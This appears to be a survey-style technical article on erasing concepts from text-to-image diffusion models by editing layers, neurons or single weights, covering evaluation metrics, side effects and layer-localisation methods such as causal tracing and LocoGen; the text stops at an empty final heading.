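# Editing layers or individual parameters to control concepts in text-to-image diffusion models

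## What does it mean to edit a layer, a neuron or a single weight?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by removing noise step by step. Its developers train it on very large collections of captioned images from the internet. Kim and Qi (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the trained model can reproduce copyrighted artistic styles, explicit content and private material from those collections. Concept erasure means changing a trained model so that it stops producing a chosen concept. A concept here is anything that a prompt can name and a viewer or classifier can recognise in an image, such as an object, a style, a person or nudity.

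Developers have other ways to keep unwanted images out. They can clean the training data and train again, as the makers of Stable Diffusion 2 did, but *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as costly and harmful to the model's performance. They can also check images after generation or steer the model while it runs, but *Empty Space* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) notes that a user who has the model's weights can get around both safeguards. Companies publish the weights of many image models for anyone to download, and a user who downloads an edited model gets the edit with it.

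Some edits rewrite the matrices that process the prompt in every layer of the network, while others change a tiny fraction of the numbers in a few of those matrices. Comparing edits of such different sizes requires knowing what the parts of the network are and how many of each it has.

### From noise and a prompt to an image

Most research on erasure uses Stable Diffusion, a family of openly published models that combine an autoencoder, a text encoder and a denoising network. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described the underlying design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*.

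The autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and can expand the latent back into an image. In Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model, a 256-by-256-pixel image becomes a 32-by-32 grid with four numbers at each position, about a fiftieth of the original data. The model does all its generation on this grid, which takes far less computation than working on pixels.

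The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes its encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a sequence of 77 vectors with 768 numbers each.

The denoising network does the drawing. During training, the developers take the latent of a real image, add a random amount of noise $\epsilon$ to get a noisy latent $z_t$, and adjust the network until it can predict the noise from $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and the encoded caption $c$. The quantity they minimise is the average squared error of that prediction:

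$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights. Generation runs the other way. It starts from a latent of pure noise, the network predicts the noise in it, the sampling procedure removes some of that noise, and the cycle repeats. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, the paper that introduced a larger successor to the early Stable Diffusion models, used 50 steps for their sample images. The decoder half of the autoencoder then converts the last latent into a picture. Because the same weights serve at every step, a single edit acts dozens of times on each image.

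One further ingredient makes the prompt count for more. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampling procedure combines them. Kim and Qi give the rule, known as classifier-free guidance, as

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big)$$

with a guidance scale $\alpha$ greater than 1. If $\alpha$ were exactly 1, the result would simply be the prediction with the prompt. Larger values exaggerate whatever difference the prompt makes. This cuts both ways for erasure. Once an edited network makes the same prediction for "a house in the style of Van Gogh" as for "a house", guidance has no trace of the style left to amplify. If the edit leaves a small difference behind, guidance multiplies that too.

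### The parts that an edit can change

In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the denoising network is a U-Net, which processes the latent at progressively coarser resolutions and then returns to the original resolution. Much of the U-Net consists of convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions of the grid. Most editing methods act on layers in the transformer blocks between the convolutions.

Each block has three kinds of layer. In a self-attention layer, every position in the image takes in information from the other positions, which helps the parts of the picture fit together. In a cross-attention layer, every position takes in information from the prompt. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. A residual connection around each layer adds the layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. Editing one layer therefore changes one term in a long sum, and the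 other layers still contribute.

Cross-attention has received the most attention from editors, and the arithmetic explains why. For each token of the prompt, with text vector $c_j$, the layer computes a key $k_j = W_K c_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V c_j$. Here $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the key and value matrices, two tables of trained weights. A third matrix computes a query $q_i$ from each position of the image. The layer compares the query with every key, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and hands the position an average of the values, weighted by those shares:

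$$o_i = \sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Keys thus govern how strongly each part of the image draws on a word, and values govern what it receives from that word. An experiment in *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) bears this out, though on a newer model called FLUX: exchanging the keys of "cat" and "dog" changed the picture little, while exchanging the values changed which animal appeared.

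These matrices are convenient to edit because they act directly on the text vectors, which are the same for every cross-attention layer at every step. An editor can therefore calculate what a changed matrix will return for the word "Picasso" without generating an image. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt enters the U-Net only through these matrices. SDXL, introduced by Podell and colleagues, also gives the U-Net a single summary vector of the whole prompt through a separate route, which an edit confined to keys and values does not change.

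### Newer models without cross-attention layers

Many current image models have dropped the U-Net. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT) in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3. This network places text tokens and small patches of the latent in one sequence and applies joint attention to all of them, so words and image patches can draw on each other. Text and image have separate weights and interact only through attention. *TIDE* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image among the models built on diffusion transformers, and adds that earlier diffusion transformers still used cross-attention.

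Fan and colleagues conclude that edits designed for cross-attention layers cannot be applied directly to FLUX, which has no such layers, and that adapted versions remove the concept only in part. They are right about direct transfer, but this does not rule out editing the weights. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports strong erasure of objects, styles and celebrities on FLUX.1 dev with a method developed for U-Nets. An MM-DiT block still has key and value matrices for the text tokens, but their input is no longer fixed. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) argues that the text vectors in these models come to carry information about the image being generated. After the first block, the vector for "Picasso" therefore depends on the image and the denoising step, so an editor can no longer calculate in advance exactly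 what a changed matrix will receive.

FLUX also uses a different text encoder. It relies largely on T5, a language model that outputs 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, about 18 times as much output as CLIP produces. Fan and colleagues searched T5's vocabulary for the words closest to "nude" and got "lean", "deer" and "girl". This is a problem for methods that use the similarity of word vectors to choose which related concepts to protect or to remove along with the target.

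Stable Diffusion 1.5 is still a common test model. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) uses it because it produces more harmful content than its successors and because earlier studies used it, which makes results comparable. Findings from Stable Diffusion 1.5 may not hold for a transformer.

### From a whole layer down to one weight

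Granularity is the size of the unit an edit targets. The largest unit is a module, such as the text encoder or the entire U-Net. The smaller units, in descending order, are the layer, the weight matrix, the neuron and the single weight, also called a parameter, which is one trained number.

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) list 32 key and value matrices for Stable Diffusion 1.5, two for each of its 16 cross-attention layers. They count 70 such layers in SDXL. Novello and Tonello put the number of weights in these matrices at 19 million for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million for SDXL. Dividing each total by the length of that model's text vectors gives the number of neurons. Podell and colleagues give this length as 768 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2,048 for SDXL.

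| Unit | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the whole U-Net | 860 million | 2.6 billion |
| Cross-attention layers | 16 | 70 |
| Key and value matrices | 32 | 140 |
| Neurons in those matrices | about 25,000 | about 166,000 |
| Weights in one such neuron | 768 | 2,048 |
| Weights in all key and value matrices | about 19 million | about 340 million |

Even an edit to every key and value matrix in the cross-attention layers changes only about 2% of the U-Net's weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 13% in SDXL. A method that rewrites "all the cross-attention layers" therefore changes a considerably larger share of SDXL. A reported percentage is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of the matrix, the cross-attention weights or the whole network.

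A neuron usually means one output of a linear layer together with all the weights that feed it. A key matrix with 768 inputs and 1,280 outputs has 1,280 neurons of 768 weights each, or 983,040 weights in total. Basu and colleagues use the word this way when they switch off 50 or 100 of 1,280 neurons. In TRuST, the method of Mansi and colleagues, a "concept neuron" is instead a single parameter in a key, query or value matrix. Switching off 100 neurons in the usual sense has the same effect as setting 76,800 weights to zero, while 100 of TRuST's concept neurons are 100 weights. A direct comparison of the two counts can therefore be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

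### Where, how many and what

Editing a model means choosing where to make the change, how many weights to change there, and how to change them. Discussions of "layer editing" and "neuron editing" often conflate these three choices.

An edit can target parts of the model outside the denoising network. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) changes only the CLIP text encoder and transfers the edited encoder to FLUX without further training. Within the U-Net, an editor can change cross-attention, self-attention, feed-forward or convolutional layers, either all the layers of one kind or only a few.

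Choosing one layer to edit doesn't determine how many of its weights change. An editor can change every weight a little or a handful of them by a lot. Novello and Tonello observe that the standard way of computing a whole-matrix edit tends to spread tiny changes across the entire matrix. Their own method adds a penalty that pushes most entries to zero, and it leaves 80% to 90% of SDXL's cross-attention weights at zero. Researchers use "sparse" both for a matrix like this, in which most weights are zero, and for an edit that changes few weights. This edit is not sparse in the second sense, since setting 80% of the weights to zero means changing at least about that many.

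As for what happens to the selected weights, there are three common answers. An editor can set them to zero, which removes their contribution for every prompt, including prompts that have nothing to do with the target. An editor can retrain them, adjusting them step by step until the network behaves as desired. Or an editor can recompute them directly from an equation, which researchers call a closed-form edit. Retraining and recomputing usually involve an anchor, the concept that takes the target's place: "painting" for "Van Gogh", say. In the general form that Kim and Qi give, with the symbols renamed, retraining looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

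$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{target}}) - \epsilon_{0}(z_t, c_{\text{anchor}})\rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the original network, whereas a closed-form edit looks for a matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert W c_{\text{target}} - W_0\, c_{\text{anchor}}\rVert^2$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix. The formulas resemble each other but measure success at different points. The first compares the output of the whole network, with every layer involved, and needs many passes through it. The second compares the output of one matrix and never consults the noise prediction, let alone an image. It is much faster, and it relies on the assumption that matching the matrix's output is enough to change the picture.

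Published classifications only partly separate these choices. Kim and Qi sort methods first by how they obtain the new weights and then by which component they change, so a method that retrains a selected fraction of the weights falls in the same class as one that retrains them all. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), another survey, sorts them by optimisation strategy, level of intervention and semantic scope. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) divides methods into guidance-based, attention-based and closed-form groups, named after the training objective, the location of the edit and the type of calculation, respectively. These groups overlap because the closed-form methods it covers also edit attention weights.

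Suppose one method retrains every cross-attention layer, another sets a few hundred feed-forward neurons to zero, and the second preserves other concepts better. The advantage could come from changing fewer weights, from editing different layers, or from zeroing instead of retraining. Only a comparison that keeps the layers and the editing operation the same can show the effect of granularity.

### Three aims

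Edits to layers, neurons and single weights have much the same aims across the field. Novello and Tonello call these aims efficacy, specificity and robustness: the edit should remove the target concept completely, preserve other concepts, and keep the target from returning under adversarial prompts, which are designed to bring it back. Mansi and colleagues count resistance to such prompts as part of effectiveness and make efficiency the third aim.

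Any one aim is easy to meet alone. A model that produces only grey noise no longer generates any unwanted concept, and an unedited model preserves everything. Specificity also depends on what the editor wants to keep. Mansi and colleagues give the example of "child drinking beer", a harmful combination of two harmless concepts. A good edit must remove the combination and leave both "child" and "beer" intact.

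Fan and colleagues showed that an intervention can be effective without being robust. They left FLUX's weights unchanged and zeroed the attention from other tokens to a target word. This removed the concept from images generated with plain prompts, but misspellings such as "Nikke" for the brand Nike or "soccerrs" for soccer brought it back.

When people can download a model and train it further, robustness also includes what *Erased but Recoverable* calls erasure persistence. This is an edit's ability to keep a concept suppressed after fine-tuning (additional training on new data). It is a stricter requirement than resisting clever prompts, because fine-tuning can change the weights that the edit set.

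## How are precision and side effects measured?

Researchers generate images from prompts for the target concept to check whether the edit removed it, and from prompts for other concepts to check for side effects. They usually have too many images to judge by eye, so they use other neural networks to score them. A good score may mean that the edit was precise, or only that the test left out the concepts it damaged.

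### Checking that the target is gone

Researchers usually evaluate edits to object concepts with an image classifier. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, used a common protocol based on the ten classes of ImageNette, a small subset of the ImageNet photo collection. They erased one class at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated 500 images per class and classified each image with ResNet50. Low accuracy on the erased class indicates removal, and high average accuracy on the other nine indicates preservation.

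Accuracy on the target class and accuracy on the other classes both need to be compared with the unedited model's scores. ResNet50 recognises only 7.2% of the cassette players generated by the unedited model, so lowering this to 0.4% is very little evidence that an edit works. This low score also reduces the average for the other classes when cassette player is one of them. The unedited model averages 86% on the other nine classes when cassette player is the target, but 76% when French horn is the target.

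A classifier's wrong label doesn't prove that an edit has removed the object. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that when an unedited model was prompted with synonyms, such as "trash truck" for "garbage truck", ResNet-50 put only 58.5% of the images in the intended class, though that class was often among its top five guesses. An edit could likewise lower accuracy by making garbage trucks look slightly odd, without removing them from any of the images.

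To measure nudity, most papers use I2P, a collection of about 4,700 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and NudeNet, a program that detects body parts. Nguyen and colleagues counted 798 detections for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, nearly half of them armpits, bellies and feet. Their edit reduced the total to 43, but detections of male genitalia fell only from 18 to 13.

Other papers count differently. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses eight body-part classes and counts only detections with a NudeNet confidence of at least 0.6. It reports 751 detections for the unedited model and 165 after UCE, a widely tested closed-form edit of cross-attention weights. That is a 78% reduction, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found 229 detections after UCE, a 71% reduction. In their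 tests of TRuST, Mansi and colleagues count images instead of body parts, and they ignore bellies and feet but include armpits. The threshold can also favour one method over another. A strict threshold probably most favours edits that leave bodies blurred or half hidden, because NudeNet detects these with lower confidence.

All these tests use ordinary prompts or a fixed list. Attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that bring the concept back, is a harder test, but it covers only the prompts an attacker found. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) reports upper bounds on the remaining risk that exceeded measured attack success rates by 16.2% on average.

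### Image quality, agreement with the prompt, and style

CLIP has an image encoder as well as the text encoder that Stable Diffusion borrows. The CLIP score compares the vector of an image $x$ with the vector of its prompt $p$:

$$\text{CLIP score} = 100 \cdot \frac{E_I(x)\cdot E_T(p)}{\lVert E_I(x)\rVert\,\lVert E_T(p)\rVert}$$

Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores about 31 on captions from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. The score drops when a picture no longer matches the main content of the prompt, but it changes little when a fine detail is wrong, such as the breed of a dog.

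The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares whole collections of images. A neural network converts every generated image and every reference photograph into features, and the formula compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. The kernel Inception distance (KID) compares the same kind of features but is more reliable for small collections. Neither measure uses the prompt, so a model that drew a dog whenever a user asked for a cat could still have good FID and KID scores, as long as its collection of images as a whole resembled the photographs.

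FID also measures distance to real photographs rather than to the unedited model's images. After Nguyen and colleagues erased nudity, FID on 30,000 COCO prompts improved from 14.13 to 12.44. This shows that the edit changed ordinary images and happened to bring them closer to COCO, but it doesn't establish that the edit made the model better.

TIFA turns the prompt into questions, such as whether there is a car and whether the car is red, and a visual question-answering model answers them from the image. The score is the share of correct answers. It detects missing objects and wrong colours, but not distortions that no question covers, such as a misshapen paw. Mansi and colleagues report a score of 0.813 for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5, so even a perfectly preserved model would score well below 1.

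Style edits are harder to measure, because a classifier trained on photographs of objects has no label for "Van Gogh". Nguyen and colleagues used LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look by comparing their features in a neural network. They took 20 prompts for each of five artists and compared the images generated before and after the edit. A successful edit should change the target artist's images a lot and the other artists' images very little. But LPIPS also rises when something other than style changes, such as when an edit moves a cypress tree to the other side of the canvas and leaves Van Gogh's brushwork intact.

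LPIPS scores also mean little unless the change to the erased concept is compared with the change to other concepts. When ESD, a method that retrains the network, erased Van Gogh, it changed the other artists' pictures by 0.303. That side effect was larger than the intended effect of the weight-zeroing edit by Nguyen and colleagues, which changed Van Gogh's pictures by 0.198 and the other artists' by 0.089.

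### How a flat average conceals a ruined neighbour

Many papers claim "no side effects" based on the average CLIP score or FID on COCO prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 of 30,000 prompts mention a cat, and that erasing "dog" lowers the CLIP score on those 150 from 31 to 21. The overall average falls only from 31.30 to 31.25. A reader would conclude that the edit had preserved everything else, although the model can no longer draw cats.

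Erasing a concept can damage related concepts more than unrelated ones. When Mansi and colleagues erased "dog" without the part of their training objective that protects other concepts, images of cats got worse while images of mountains and rocks stayed the same. Most COCO prompts are more like the unrelated concepts, so tests on COCO can miss this damage.

In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) erased a single dog breed, the Chesapeake Bay retriever, and measured how often a classifier still recognised the other breeds, on a scale where the unedited model scores 100%. After UCE, accuracy on the other breeds fell to 49%, but the CLIP score fell only from 34.97 to 34.14. After AdaVD, which needs no training, accuracy fell to 61% and the CLIP score rose to 35.03. The CLIP score probably stayed high because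 a picture of a generic dog still matches a prompt for a particular breed quite well.

### Tests built from related concepts

*UnlearnCanvas* (2024) was an early attempt at a more demanding test. According to *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, the evaluator first fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the benchmark's images, then uses prompts that combine one of 51 styles with one of 20 objects. Each edit gets three scores. Unlearning accuracy is the share of target prompts for which a classifier no longer finds the target. In-domain retention covers other concepts of the same kind, such as the other styles when the target is a style, and cross-domain retention covers concepts of the other kind. *UnlearnCanvas* also tests removing style-object combinations and erasing several concepts in sequence.

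An average of the six scores can hide drops in individual ones. Dai and colleagues tested a method that edits the prompt's vectors instead of the model's weights, and reported that it raised the average from 95.49 to 95.80, but both retention scores for object erasure fell by more than three points. In-domain retention is itself an average over similar and dissimilar styles. The results also may not carry over to the models people download, because the tested model had just learned these styles from a uniform dataset.

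*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) widens the evaluation to 33 concepts, including celebrities and copyrighted characters, and six perspectives. No method it tested was best on all six. Later benchmarks focus on relationships between concepts. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tests concepts that look alike, concepts related in meaning, and binomials (words that commonly occur as a pair). It finds both lost concepts and visible flaws in the images.

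*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) introduced SEE, the most systematic of these tests. It combines 79 everyday objects, grouped into 11 broader classes, with sizes, colours and materials to give 5,056 prompts such as "small red metallic chair". Under this hierarchy, erasing "car" should remove "red car" and leave "bus" intact. Across six editing methods, accuracy on the concepts that should have stayed fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%, with the largest drops for concepts nearest the target. After a broad class such as "vehicle" was erased, prompts for its members still produced them in more than 80% of cases across six categories. Attributes also moved between objects. For example, with "couch" erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

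These results barely depend on which model scores the images. Saha and colleagues repeated the scoring with CLIP and three question-answering models, and the four accuracies for each method were within three points of each other. The results depend much more on which concepts are tested. When Nguyen and colleagues used UCE to erase "English springer" in their ImageNette test, accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly, from 76% to 78%. In SEE, accuracy fell by 25 points with UCE. The two groups may have configured UCE differently, but ImageNette also contains just one dog, one fish and one building, so it has hardly any closely related concepts that the erasure could damage.

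Prompts about related concepts also reveal incomplete removal. In *Erasing with Precision* (2025), a model with "Van Gogh style" erased still painted in his style when given the prompt "A painting of starry night". A test that used only the artist's name would have missed this.

All these benchmarks rely on someone deciding in advance which concepts are related. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, avoid this by testing every concept in a set against every other. For each pair they measure how much erasing concept $a$ lowers the quality $q$ of concept $b$, averaged over $n$ random seeds $s$:

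$$I(a \to b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\big[\,q_s(b, M) - q_s(b, M_{-a})\,\big]$$

where $M$ is the unedited model and $M_{-a}$ the model without $a$. They did this for 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes with three methods, which took 900 edited models and 360,000 images. In one of their examples, erasing George W. Bush damaged Tony Blair and spared Arnold Schwarzenegger. A list of names ordered by spelling or by profession would not necessarily have predicted that.

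### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular when it uses the same metric that guided the edit. TRuST retrains the weights that most affect the CLIP score between the target prompt and the image. Mansi and colleagues report falling CLIP scores as evidence that TRuST removes combinations of concepts, and compare it on this measure with methods that didn't use CLIP to choose weights. An edit can lower a CLIP score by changing details that CLIP responds to but people don't. Mansi and colleagues argue that CLIP is a natural choice because Stable Diffusion 1.5 already uses a CLIP text encoder. This is a drawback for evaluation, since the model, the weight selection and the evaluation may all share the same weaknesses.

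Evaluation can also be circular when it shares data with training. TRuST uses images from the COCO validation set to protect other concepts during training, and the test of ordinary image quality draws on the same set. Mansi and colleagues checked for this by protecting 40 COCO concepts and testing on 40 others. CLIP scores fell slightly for both groups, and no further for the unprotected one. This is reassuring about ordinary COCO objects, but the check again relies on CLIP scores and does not measure effects on concepts close to the target. Their strongest evidence comes from evaluation tools that were not used in the selection, such as NudeNet.

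The effect of circularity can sometimes be calculated. Dai and colleagues' method includes a step that directly lowers the image's CLIP similarity to the target, and they also use CLIP to grade the method on SEE. When they tested the components separately, the one containing the CLIP step reduced evasion only from 29.5% to 29.4%, while the one that identifies which words refer to the target reduced it to 12.2%. Most of the gain therefore can't come from optimising for the CLIP score. Nguyen and colleagues avoid the problem for objects by using the network's noise predictions to choose weights and ResNet50 to grade the results.

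### How settings change the verdict

Scores based on few images are less certain. Shi and colleagues report target accuracies that are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 images per target. With 25 images, the difference between 0% and 4% is a single image. If none of 25 independent images shows the target, the true rate could still be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level, compared with 0.6% if none of 500 does.

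Random seeds also matter, because a different starting noise gives a different picture even without an edit. After generating the images for people and scenes, Benitez Pereira and colleagues discovered that their software had used different seeds where it should have used the same ones. They corrected the error only for dog breeds. Such a mistake most affects measures that compare two pictures pixel by pixel.

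Results also depend on the anchor, the concept that replaces the target. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied only the anchor, keeping the erasure algorithm and all other settings fixed. Anchors that overlapped with the target removed it least and did less damage, while distant, unrelated anchors removed more and did the most damage, especially to concepts near the target.

Authors also have to rerun competing methods, sometimes without full instructions. Nguyen and colleagues compared their edit with ConceptPrune, which zeroes neurons. The ConceptPrune paper gave no value for the threshold that decides which neurons to zero, so they chose 0.5 as a compromise between removal and preservation. They also ran the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, although its developers had tested it only on 1.5. ResNet50 still recognised 37% of the gas pumps after they used ConceptPrune to remove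 them. It is unclear how much of this failure was due to the method rather than the guessed threshold.

*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) runs twelve methods and nine metrics through one shared pipeline, which removes many accidental differences. The shared pipeline doesn't make the edits equally strong, because each method's default setting fixes it at one point between weak and aggressive erasure.

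### Comparing whole curves

Nearly every method has a setting for strength, such as the number of weights to change or the number of training steps, and its measured precision can depend heavily on that setting. Nguyen and colleagues located weights that work against a concept and multiplied them by 1.5, 2 or 3. At 1.5, the edit had no effect, with average accuracy at 78% on both the target and the other classes. At 2, accuracy was 3.5% on the target and 71% on the others. Raising the multiplier to 3 lowered target accuracy only slightly further, to 0.2%, but reduced accuracy on the other classes to 36%.

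A fair comparison runs each method at several strengths and plots preservation against removal. The following numbers are invented to show how such curves can cross:

| Target removed | Neighbours kept, method A | Neighbours kept, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 92% |
| 80% | 93% | 89% |
| 90% | 86% | 86% |
| 95% | 74% | 82% |
| 99% | 51% | 76% |

Published results on side effects can be misleading when methods remove the target concept to different degrees. Suppose method A keeps 93% of neighbouring concepts at 80% removal, while method B keeps 76% at 99% removal. If B keeps more than A when both remove at least 95%, A is the better choice only when weaker removal is enough.

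Combined scores try to compress the curve into one number, and each contains a decision about what matters. Mansi and colleagues average unlearning accuracy with retaining accuracy, the share of other prompts that still produce the right concept. An unedited model gets 0% and 100%, and a model that outputs only noise gets 100% and 0%, so both average 50%. Shi and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives both of them zero. Zhang and colleagues set a threshold $\tau$ for sufficient removal $S$ and multiply by the absence of damage $D$:

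$$\min\!\left(\frac{S}{\tau},\,1\right)\,(1 - D)$$

Once removal exceeds the threshold, only preservation affects the score. This suits a user who knows how much removal is enough, but the ranking of A and B in the table would still depend on $\tau$.

Benitez Pereira and colleagues recommend another approach, equalization, in which all methods are tuned to the same level of removal before their damage is compared. In their demonstration, however, they matched the methods' average change in CLIP score on the retained concepts as well as on the targets. Their results for people and scenes can therefore show which concepts each method damages, but they do not reliably show which method does less damage overall.

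Full curves take a lot of computation, since every point requires another edited model and another set of images. Testing five strengths for each edit in the *I-CARE* demonstration would have required 4,500 models. A study with fewer targets, a few close neighbours for each and several strengths would need far less computation and would still show where the curves cross.

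## How are the layers that carry a concept found?

Editing only a few layers requires first finding the ones the target concept depends on, which researchers call localisation. Most methods interfere with one part of the model and check whether the concept appears or disappears in the image. They interfere in different ways, and two methods can identify different layers of the same model.

### Causal tracing: restoring one layer

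Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted a method that earlier researchers had used to find where language models store facts. The method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model draws "a house in the style of Van Gogh" as usual, and the researchers save every layer's activations, the numbers it outputs.
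2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that stand for "Van Gogh" before these enter the text encoder. The picture loses the style.
3. In the restored run, they keep the corrupted prompt but overwrite one layer's activations with those from the clean run, at every denoising step.

If the style returns, the layer counts as a causal state for that style. The researchers repeated the third run for each of the 70 layers they distinguished in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion, and for the layers of its text encoder at each token of the prompt. They scored each layer by its indirect effect:

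$$\left|\,\text{CLIP}(x_{\text{restored}}, c) - \text{CLIP}(x_{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\right|$$

where $x$ is an image and $c$ the original caption. The corrupted image is the same for every layer, so in practice they ranked layers by the first term alone.

To set a score threshold, people looked at restored images for ten prompts per attribute and marked the layers that had brought the attribute back. The lowest average CLIP score among those layers became the threshold for 1,344 captions about objects, styles, colours and actions. This lenient rule probably makes knowledge look more widely spread across layers than a stricter one would.

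The causal layers were spread across the U-Net, more densely in its second half, and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer could restore style but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network could restore only actions. Cross-attention otherwise mattered little, and most causal states were in self-attention layers and convolutional blocks.

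In the text encoder, by contrast, all four attributes had a single causal state, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in "Van Gogh"). This may be partly due to where the noise enters. Each token in CLIP's text encoder takes in information from the tokens before it, so restoring the first layer repairs the signal before later layers pass it on, whereas by the fifth layer other tokens have already absorbed the noise. Even so, the location was useful for editing. The team's editing method, Diff-QuickFix, removed concepts when applied to this layer but had little effect in the encoder's other self-attention layers.

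In their 2024 paper, Basu and colleagues repeated the tracing on newer models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed the same pattern as its predecessor. In SDXL, only about 5% of the U-Net's layers were causal, and the two text encoders had no single causal state. DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 text encoder, had no strong causal state in either its U-Net or its text encoder. They concluded that a single causal state arises only when a model uses a CLIP encoder by itself. That fits their results, but SDXL and DeepFloyd were the only models they tested without that setup.

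### LocoGen: replacing the prompt in a few layers

The 2024 paper introduced another method, LocoGen, which changes the text that cross-attention layers receive. It keeps the starting noise the same and gives most of the layers the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", but gives $m$ adjacent layers "a painting". If the house loses its swirling brushstrokes, those $m$ layers control the style.

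LocoGen tries only sets of adjacent layers, because SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers contain about 12 million sets of five but only 66 sets of five neighbours. For each set, the method generates images from a list of prompts, averages their CLIP scores against the original wording, and selects the set with the lowest average. For facts, such as who the British monarch is, it instead selects the set with the highest score against the corrected wording. The researchers chose the smallest set size $m$ that passed a threshold. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score for style stopped falling after $m=2$. Testing only neighbours saves a lot of computation, but LocoGen can't find two distant layers that control a concept together.

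In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Basu and colleagues found that style depended on layers 8 and 9, and objects on layers 6 and 7. All four are close to the middle of the U-Net, where the latent grid is coarse. In SDXL, layers 45 to 47 controlled style, and layers 15 to 19 controlled objects.

OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, had the same locations as the original. The researchers took this as a sign that locations depend more on a model's architecture than on its training data. But OpenJourney also inherited its weights from Stable Diffusion, so the result shows only that fine-tuning didn't change the locations. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar U-Net, but control of objects started at layer 8 instead of layer 6, so architecture can't be the whole explanation. Its different text encoder may account for the shift.

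LocoGen selects layers by CLIP score, so the researchers also asked five people to judge the results. Each person compared 132 pairs of images, one generated normally and one with the prompt replaced in the selected layers, and rated the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The paper reports a verification rate of 92.58%, but this counts every rating above 1. The full distribution is less impressive for style:

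| Rating | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| 4 or higher | 38% | 62% | 87% |
| 5 | 14% | 39% | 59% |

Replacing the prompt in the selected layers therefore usually weakened a style without removing it. The raters saw no pairs in which the prompt was replaced in other layers, so their answers confirm only that the selected layers have an effect. The evidence that these layers matter more than the rest comes from the CLIP scores alone.

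The layers LocoGen found in DeepFloyd varied with the prompt. The layers for the British monarch started at layer 6, and those for the president of the United States at layer 12. For artistic style, they started at layer 12 for Van Gogh and layer 16 for Monet. An editor could look up where "style" was in the other models, but would have to repeat the search for each artist in DeepFloyd.

### Why restoring and replacing give different answers

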